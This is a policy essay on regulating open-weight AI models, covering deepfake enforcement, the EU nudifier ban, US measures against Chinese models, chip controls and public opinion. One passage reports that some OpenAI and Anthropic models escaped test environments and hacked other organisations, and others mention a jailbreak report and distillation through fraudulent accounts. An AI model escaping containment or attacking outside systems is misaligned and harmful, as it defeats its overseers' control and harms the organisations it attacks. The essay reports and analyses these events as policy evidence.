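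Amodei worries that attackers with a capable model could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while preparing a defence would take years. A single group that could afford to restore the filtered knowledge might be enough for such an attack. Filtering is still worth requiring because it costs little and seems to do little harm to the model. But filtering would not make a model safe to publish if the model could cause a catastrophe once someone restored the missing knowledge.

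The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models already encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release. To make that a testable duty, a regulator would have to specify the attacker the model must withstand. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, subject knowledge, money and time. A company could then show, for example, that its model still lacks certain biology knowledge after experts spend $1 million trying to retrain it.

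Regulators have no comparable safeguard to require for hacking, because no developer has shown that it can permanently remove a model's hacking ability while keeping the model good at programming. If that ability makes a model too dangerous to release, regulators can only require the developer to withhold the weights, at least until defenders have had time to prepare.

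## What can be enforced once the weights are public?

Even after a model's weights are public, many of its users depend on a company to host the file, rent them hardware or sell them a finished app, and a government can give those companies orders. Sexual deepfakes are a good test of what such orders achieve because they have alarmed the public for years, people often make them with downloadable models, and governments and companies have acted against them at almost every stage.

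| Target | What it can see | What it can refuse | Where users can go instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Descriptions, uploaders, download counts | To list a model or keep an account | Another hub, a file-sharing network, a private copy |
| Cloud host | Who pays and how much computing they use, and often their requests if it runs the model for them | To rent out hardware or run the model | A host abroad, or a home computer for small models |
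| App store | The app, its developer and its description | To list the app | The same service's website |
| Payment company | The merchant and each payment | To serve the merchant | Another processor, cryptocurrency |
| Deployer | Its customers' requests and the model's answers | A harmful request | Another product, or the model itself |

### Model hubs

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people. Nearly all were on Civitai, a hub for image models, where they were downloaded almost 15 million times from November 2022 to about the end of 2024. Of roughly 2,000 that the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Some of the women were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

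The researchers made no images, so their count doesn't show how many deepfakes people produced or how many were sexual. It also leaves out privately shared models.

Most of these files are LoRA adapters, small additions to a larger image model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. According to online tutorials, a person with about 20 photographs and a good gaming graphics card can train one in as little as 15 minutes. Deleting an adapter therefore doesn't stop someone who is willing to make another. But the adapters were downloaded more than 400 times each on average, so most users probably had not made their own.

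About 1,400 Civitai accounts had uploaded 96% of the models. They were half of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded any, and the other half had uploaded one each. Banning the 1,400 accounts could have sharply reduced the supply, at least until their owners opened new accounts.

Civitai banned sexual images of real people on its site but not models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by choosing a harmless example picture. Hugging Face had a stricter rule that required consent, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai did better at keeping out models designed to depict children realistically. The researchers found none, and the site had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material.

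In May 2025, the month its card processor dropped it, Civitai banned all models of real people. It cited new American and European laws and said the payment companies that might replace the processor required the change. 404 Media reported that by July users had copied more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The ban probably made many of the others harder to find, although people may have saved them or moved them to less visible sites.

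### Cloud hosts and website services

A person who cannot run a model at home can use someone else's copy. Hugging Face hosts small apps called Spaces that run a model in the visitor's browser window. Its rules ban sexual images made without consent, but The Next Web reports that when the research group AI Forensics audited a sample of Spaces, only 3% moderated their own output. The outlet also notes that closing one app leaves the underlying model on Hugging Face, where another app can use it.

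"Nudify" sites are even easier to use. A customer uploads an ordinary photograph of someone and gets a fake nude within minutes. *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Austria's Green party, Die Grünen, summarises tests that the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the publication Indicator ran on the ten most visited nudify sites in the EU. The testers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. No site rejected it, eight started processing it without payment, and five delivered a free nude. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick.

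All ten sites used Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack and speeds up their pages. Eight let customers log in with a Google account. Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Among Infrastructure Providers Serving Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) describes a study that found similar suppliers behind 88 sites that publish deepfakes. The five dominant ones were Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton's email service. The suppliers' terms often prohibit harmful content. Google replied that it could not investigate without the sites' addresses.

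A site that loses one supplier can look for another, and its users can move to another site. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, after which many of the forum's 90,000 subscribers moved to a site called MrDeepFakes. It became a place to publish deepfakes and get help making them. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had ended its service and that the site had lost data. It did not name the provider or explain the provider's decision. Losing one supplier apparently closed a site that had stayed open through seven years of criticism, although its users could again go elsewhere.

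### App stores and the DeepSeek bans

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's chatbot app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices.

None of these measures affected the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, which anyone could still download from Hugging Face. Microsoft and other American companies also offered R1 on their own servers. This was a limited failure, because officials were mainly worried about DeepSeek collecting users' data, and a company that runs R1 on its own machines sends no data to DeepSeek. Removing the app would have achieved very little if officials had been worried about what the model could do.

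Removing a nudify app from a store has a similar limit, since many of these services also run as websites. Removal may still matter for teenagers, who can come across an app in a store without looking for it. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the European Commission asked Google and Apple how they keep users, including minors, from downloading illegal nudify apps.

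### Payment companies and advertising

Payment companies can hurt a site without knowing how its model works, because they only need to identify the merchant. At least five of the ten nudify sites took payment through companies such as Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. If these companies withdrew, visitors could still make free images, but the sites would lose income they need to keep running. The sites could switch to cryptocurrency, but that would probably put off many casual customers.

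Civitai had allowed models of real people for two and a half years before payment companies forced it to stop. But payment companies may not set the same limits a court would. Civitai's processor had objected to AI-generated explicit content in general, including images of people who do not exist. A business also gets no court hearing before it loses its processor, and it may not find out exactly which rule it broke.

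Nudify tools gain new customers through advertising. Indicator found that Meta ran at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 of these tools on Facebook and Instagram in the autumn of 2025. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* notes that Meta blocks searches for words such as "nudify" and is suing one advertiser, but that the problem is still widespread. Enforcers can reach Meta, which sees every advertisement before it runs and can reject it. The difficulty is catching disguised advertisements.

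### Grok and the European ban

The largest scandal involved Grok, a model served online rather than downloaded. In late December 2025 the social network X gave its users a Grok picture-editing feature, and many used it to undress women and girls in photographs. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. The group extrapolated from a sample, and other counts are much lower. AI Forensics found tens of thousands of sexualising posts, according to an interview published by the EESC, an EU advisory body.

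X limited image generation to paying customers in January and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. But Reuters reporters still got sexualised images of people from Grok in tests later that month, even after telling it that those people had not consented.

About 50 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on nudify apps in January (Agerpres, 2026). The EU's existing law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, covers deepfakes only when people share them on a platform, as *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* explains (Seck and Maier, 2026). The EU therefore added a ban to its AI Act, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

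The new text prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover, whichever is higher. The ban also covers general image generators and chatbots that can make such images, unless they have adequate safeguards, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a German guide to the rules. An official at Luxembourg's data protection authority therefore told Soares that the ban was "not a strict prohibition" (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, 2026).

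This approach suits deployers. A company that builds an image service on Stable Diffusion can check requests and refuse the harmful ones, even if the model's original developer did nothing. But a person running Stable Diffusion at home can leave out the checks. Holding the original developer liable for that person's misuse would give the authorities someone to fine, but the German guide reports AlgorithmWatch's warning that liability for every conceivable misuse would cripple open research and favour the largest companies.

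*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudify sites were still online on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities to enforce the AI Act, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The Commission is still taking comments on guidelines for the ban, until January 2027. We can't infer much from the first day about how the law will work in a year, but most of these sites did not close just because the law changed.

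### Did nudify sites lose visitors?

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites. His office said that by mid-2025 ten had gone offline or blocked Californians. Judging by Indicator's figures, visitors had plenty of alternatives. Ten of the largest sites it tracks received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of them, Clothoff, received more than twice its earlier monthly average. Enforcement may have slowed the growth in traffic but evidently did not reverse it.

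Later totals are larger. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, counted an average of more than 40 million unique visitors a month at 181 sites from December 2025 to March 2026, according to 444. The ten sites in the Agora and Indicator tests had more than 38 million visits in October 2026. These counts cannot show a trend because they cover different lists of sites, and one person can make many visits.

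The October 2026 figures, which include about 6.3 million visits from the EU, give a baseline for measuring the EU's ban. If EU visits fall in 2027 while others do not, the ban will be a plausible reason, though researchers would also have to check whether users in the EU had switched to VPNs. Even if all EU visits stopped, the sites would keep roughly five-sixths of their traffic.

Traffic is only a rough measure of harm. A visitor may make no images or hundreds, and none of these counts includes the people in the photographs.

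### Should American firms be barred from Chinese models?

In July 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the model's performance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said possible responses included sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to a company. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the White House preferred to ban only specific models.

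In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei objected that barring American businesses from using these models would not affect attackers and would protect American AI companies from competition. The *Times* also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His statement and the report could both be true if the lobbying was for a restriction narrower than a ban.

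MacCarthy also opposes a blanket ban but wants to outlaw individual models that fail a safety test. He argues that attackers would still have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, all of which American law can reach. He says outlawing a model would push it underground and make it unattractive to ordinary users. He adds that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws.

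Amodei is right about a rule that covers only American businesses. A ban on business use would not have deterred the hackers who, as Ding and Anderson reported, used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. It would mostly stop people who were doing nothing wrong from using the model.

MacCarthy's proposal would do more because it also covers the companies that supply attackers. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 specialised chips, so many people would have to rent them, and American cloud companies could refuse to provide them. But he overstates how much attackers need these companies. LLaMA spread through BitTorrent, a cloud company in another country could host Kimi K3, and smaller models run on home computers. Attackers can also fool cloud companies. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million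 exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

MacCarthy's comparisons only partly support his argument. Guns, unlike model weights, are physical objects that police can seize. Copyright enforcement persuaded some users to pay but never made music hard to find. A company can remove child sexual abuse material without upsetting lawful customers, because there are none, whereas thousands of businesses may depend on a model that fails a test. MacCarthy accepts that companies and customers outside American jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem, and he wants China's help with them.

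The government would also need suitable legal powers. Stout points out that an Entity List designation would not stop an American from downloading a public model, because it restricts exports to the listed company. The main law on emergency economic sanctions exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects rules on services and transactions to do better in court. He would rely on the companies that provide access to models, because they can see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator can.

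*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the United States had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was considering narrower limits. The China FIREWALL Act would keep federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models by ten named Chinese developers, or models that others derived from them by fine-tuning or distillation.

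A government can enforce a purchasing rule fairly easily, since suppliers want its contracts and can lose them for lying. But an official inspecting a finished product may not be able to tell which model it uses, especially after further training. A distilled model contains none of the original weights. Purchasing rules would also leave private companies free to use the same models, though Zhou expects some government suppliers to avoid those models in all their work to be safe.

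The newest American measure, the Commerce Department's limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, took effect on 19 November. Guidance of 1 December gave some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Z.ai had already missed its November target for GLM-5.5. Anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* blame that delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and say the new limits could push the release into 2027. They also say Moonshot's next flagship could slip to about the middle of 2027. Meanwhile, American companies can keep using Kimi K3.

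### Making users pay for the harm

A law against a harmful act applies wherever the offender got the model. The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including deepfakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, which helps victims even when nobody can identify the offender.

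The Act does not ban making an image and keeping it private, and a victim has to find an image before asking for its removal. From 2027, EU countries must punish people who make sexual deepfakes and then share them publicly, according to Seck and Maier. Some American states go further and punish creation itself, but Ding and colleagues found that several of these laws do not clearly define the creator. The creator could be the person who typed the request, the company that ran the app or the developer of the model.

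Lawsuits work best against deployers. A bank that uses an open-weight model to assess loans has an address, assets and a reputation, so the risk of paying damages gives it a reason to test the model first. The bank can decide how to prevent harm, and the government does not need to know how many copies of the model exist. Victims still have to prove their case, which is often difficult. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, told Soares that people who make or share sexual images should have to prove they had consent.

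Anonymous offenders can escape enforcement. Someone who makes a deepfake at home and posts it from a false account is hard to trace unless the platform or internet provider can identify them. If they live abroad, a court may order damages that the victim cannot collect. Longer sentences would do little to deter offenders when prosecutions are rare.

Liability also deters too little when the possible harm is far larger than the offender's wealth. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets uses a model in a way that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so a $1 million safeguard that removes the risk is worth buying. But the company can lose at most its $10 million, so its own expected loss is only $10,000, and it saves money by skipping the safeguard. Requiring insurance could correct this if insurers charged careless companies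 more, although few insurers might offer $10 billion of cover. The requirement would not stop someone who wants to cause the disaster and never applies for a policy.

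## Does public alarm reach the levers that work?

A government can do most about a dangerous model before anyone publishes it, by limiting the developer's access to chips or ordering it to keep the weights private. Frightened voters may push officials towards those measures or towards easier ones. Political scientists and economists have different theories of how alarm becomes law, and these theories predict that the laws will have different targets.

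### Disasters and coalitions

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that a serious problem rarely gets officials' attention without a crisis, a disaster or a powerful symbol, which he called a focusing event. Advocates usually have their favourite solutions ready and attach them to whatever problem comes up. If he is right, officials will choose a visible target and a measure that somebody has already drafted.

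Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, tested the idea on natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most of them changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and interest groups often tried to expand or contain those issues afterwards. The visibility of the harm also mattered. In *After Disaster*, Birkland contrasts the Exxon Valdez oil spill with the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The spill's visible damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law, while the accident's effects were harder to see and led to less change. Birkland (2018) warned against assuming that such events speed up the policies that address the real problem.

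Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* takes its title from laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they had no legal competitors that day. According to the Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience*, Yandle's theory holds that a regulation needs both kinds of supporter to emerge and endure. Cafe Hayek (2025) quotes Yandle as saying that industry wants "protection from competition, from technological change" and from losses. His theory predicts that rules will hurt the rivals of some organised group. It also suggests that a rule will fail if the companies that would lose from it are stronger than those that would gain.

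### Whom the alarm reached

| Trigger | Target | Speed | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak report, June 2026 | Two served Anthropic models | Three days after their launch | Controls for 18 days, then stronger safeguards |
| Launch of Kimi K3, July 2026 | Chinese developers and American firms that host their models | Weeks of debate | No ban |
| Intrusions by AI agents, July 2026 | Developers' own training and internal controls | Weeks for the first pause, 11 weeks for an accord | Temporary pauses and voluntary promises |
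| Sexual deepfakes made with Grok, from December 2025 | Companies that sell or run image tools | 11 months | EU ban in force, most of the biggest nudify sites still online on its first day |
| Killing with a gun that was probably printed, December 2024 | Sellers of 3D printers in New York | 17 months to pass a law | Blocking duty from 2029 at the earliest |
| Nvidia scandal, November 2026 | Chips rented to Chinese companies abroad | About a week after Nvidia's chief executive resigned | Licensing rule in force |

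In most of these cases, governments acted against companies with a known address and a reason to obey. How quickly they acted depended mainly on whether they needed a new law. The US Commerce Department stopped Anthropic with a letter, while the EU and New York had to legislate. None of the measures removed a copy of a model or a gun design that someone already had.

Anthropic was also an easy target because it had few allies. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in February, and that Anthropic then disputed the seriousness of the flaw that worried the White House. No comparable group of companies had a stake in keeping Anthropic's two models online.

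Kimi K3 had many more defenders. Officials had explored restrictions on Chinese models since 2025, and the Commerce Department had reportedly drafted rules that summer, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked the rules until Kimi K3 revived the idea. Kingdon's theory explains why the old drafts returned after a shock, but Yandle's better explains why they failed again, because much of the American technology industry opposed a ban.

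Public alarm moved closer to training, the stage at which a government can still prevent a release, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and announced a broader pause in September. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". But the companies decided when to stop and can decide when to resume.

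The rule on renting chips legally restricts access to computing power. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The rule came out a week later, on 16 November. VOA's Ukrainian service reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the scandal. But the House had already passed a bill on remote access in January, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. It may also have weakened Nvidia, which has a lot to lose from chip controls.

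### The industry letter of July 2026

Fortune (2026) reports that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published an open letter defending open-weight models on 24 July 2026, eight days after the launch of Kimi K3. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 signatories by 2 August. The later version of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists roughly 270, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign.

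Many signatories would lose business if the government restricted open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who train or run them, and Microsoft and Google sell access to them through their cloud services. Start-ups use open models to avoid paying Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI signed late, although the *New York Times* reported that the company was privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models.

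The letter argues on economic grounds that start-ups, universities and hospitals can build on a good model without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. Competition then lowers costs, and customers can keep control of their data and change suppliers. The letter also defends ordinary distillation as a common technique, but accepts that governments may act against unlawful copying of closed models.

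On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and repair flaws in a model they can download. They warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they reject prohibition as the answer.

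The June shutdown supports the warning about relying on a few suppliers, because every Fable 5 customer lost the model on the same evening. The comparison with open-source software is weaker, because nobody can read weights the way programmers read code. Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected the claim that open models necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The letter also leaves open whether a developer should have to pass a safety test before publishing a very capable model.

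Smaller companies campaigned separately. The Little Tech Association, a new group of about 200 members, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to oppose a ban on Chinese open models, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). The Week quotes a letter in which a coalition of the same size, probably the same one, argued that restrictions on the models "wouldn't stop their proliferation" but would weaken American start-ups.

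### Did the lobbying work?

Eleven days after the letter was published, White House officials told technology companies about the testing exemption for open-weight models. The timing suggests a connection, as MacCarthy argues, but the news reports of the meeting do not say that officials gave the letter as a reason.

There is better evidence that lobbying helped stop a ban on Chinese models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a *New York Times* investigation based on accounts from more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials. Senior administration officials had debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers. After an industry outcry, they turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials also expected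 no tough measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September, so diplomacy may have contributed.

The testing exemption may also have had other causes. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open models did not yet match the best American served models. The programme was meant for models with the strongest hacking abilities. Exempt open models might still face review after a jump in capability, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua. The letter probably made the exemption easier to adopt, but officials might have chosen it anyway.

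The administration kept looking for milder ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. In November it was considering making American companies disclose that they use them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The rule would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It would put pressure on well-known businesses with reputations to protect, but hackers would ignore it.

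Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted this approach. He expected the government to create enough legal risk to make regulated businesses avoid Chinese models, but not enough to stop large cloud companies from hosting them. He thought losing those hosts would "just drive startups to sketchier providers".

### Data centres

Local campaigns against data centres could limit computing power without mentioning AI safety. Residents often object to a site's noise or its demand for power and water. New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres by August 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The center's survey found that 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area in June and July, up from 49% in February and March.

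Over the same months, people's views of AI barely changed. Heavy users of AI were much less likely than non-users to expect it to harm the country (29% versus 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% versus 64%). This suggests much of the opposition is to the data centres themselves rather than to AI.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll in which 57% of voters chose to ban local data centres when the only alternative was to allow them with no AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included rules on safety, transparency and jobs. None of those rules dealt with noise or water, so the drop seems to suggest that some of the opposition is about AI rather than local nuisance. But the first question gave people who wanted AI regulation no other way to ask for it, so the 57% probably includes many who did not mind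 the data centres themselves.

It is too early to measure whether the pauses have reduced AI training, because large sites take years to plan and build. A pause on permits does not close existing sites, and a developer could free enough chips for a training run by serving fewer customers. A run may need only part of a site. The 29,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would draw about 40 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server and cooling, while a large new site can draw hundreds of megawatts.

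Training can also move more easily than many other industrial activities, because the chips do not have to be near the model's users. A company that cannot build in Texas can try another state or country. Blocking a site mostly changes where chips go if the industry is short of chips, but it reduces the total amount of training if the industry is short of places with enough electricity.

If pauses stopped a fifth of a year's planned capacity and developers couldn't find other sites, the loss would be equivalent to a delay of about three months. This assumes new capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as sales of AI computing power have grown. Pauses across many states and allied countries could cause longer delays. They would slow useful services as well as dangerous training, and Chinese developers with sites elsewhere could continue.

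### What the public wants restricted

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but few want to stop it. In the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In September, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow AI down without ending its development. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an October poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

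These views predate the alarms of 2026. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland found that majorities in both parties supported five proposals in Congress to regulate AI, even though respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation.

Most people polled about specific measures support those aimed at chips and developers. Verasight (2026) found that 81% would let the federal government block the release of AI systems it considers risky. In a June survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), voters preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They also preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on more powerful models, by 66% to 21%. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports that 66% supported the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to limit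 chip exports, and 13% opposed it. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found that 58% wanted a complete ban on advanced chip exports to China.

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for a cautious approach to AI, and its questions may have favoured regulation. For example, it described having no regulation as placing all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Still, pollsters with different interests have also found majorities for stricter rules, so the general result is probably sound.

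Pollsters have rarely asked people to distinguish open-weight models from served ones. The clearest figures come from 2023, when the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reported that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models, 23% supported it, and the remaining 30% took neither side. That was long before American businesses relied on models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

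In the June 2026 survey, 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Taken literally, this demand would rule out publishing the most powerful models, since nobody could switch off every copy. Some respondents might have answered differently if the question had mentioned this consequence.

### Does alarm make control harder or easier?

One objection to alarm-driven restrictions is that they punish the companies that are easiest to control. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, and some customers then looked for models that no government could withdraw. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told Dawn that large companies no longer buy from only one developer. If more of them keep a downloadable model as a backup, the next order will have less effect, and AI developers will see less of what these companies do. But safety orders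 are rarely meant to stop businesses that want a reliable supplier, so their departure reduces the developer's influence more than it increases the immediate danger.

The case for alarm is that steady public concern rarely produces a law by itself. Americans' demand for regulation was as high in the spring of 2026 as in the summer, but Congress passed no law on releasing models. Events changed what officials were willing to do. The White House had opposed regulation, but its testing initiative sped up after Anthropic warned in April about Mythos's hacking abilities. The government also got promises about Anthropic's future models after the jailbreak report, and the Nvidia scandal preceded the chip-renting rule. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of leading developers, including Amodei, also asked the US government in July to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated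 AI development.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. A limit on everyone's progress could indeed help the companies already in front and still prevent harm. The possible commercial motive is a reason for governments to write their own tests and apply them to every developer.

The evidence from 2026 favours the view that public alarm makes control possible, at least for chips and large developers. But alarm rarely gives officials time to design a new measure. The chip-renting rule could follow a scandal within a week because Congress and the Commerce Department had already worked on the problem. A government that wanted to control the release of dangerous weights would need a narrow rule and a working test ready before the next scare. Otherwise, officials would probably fall back on their existing powers, which let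 them close a service in an evening but not recall weights that have already been released.
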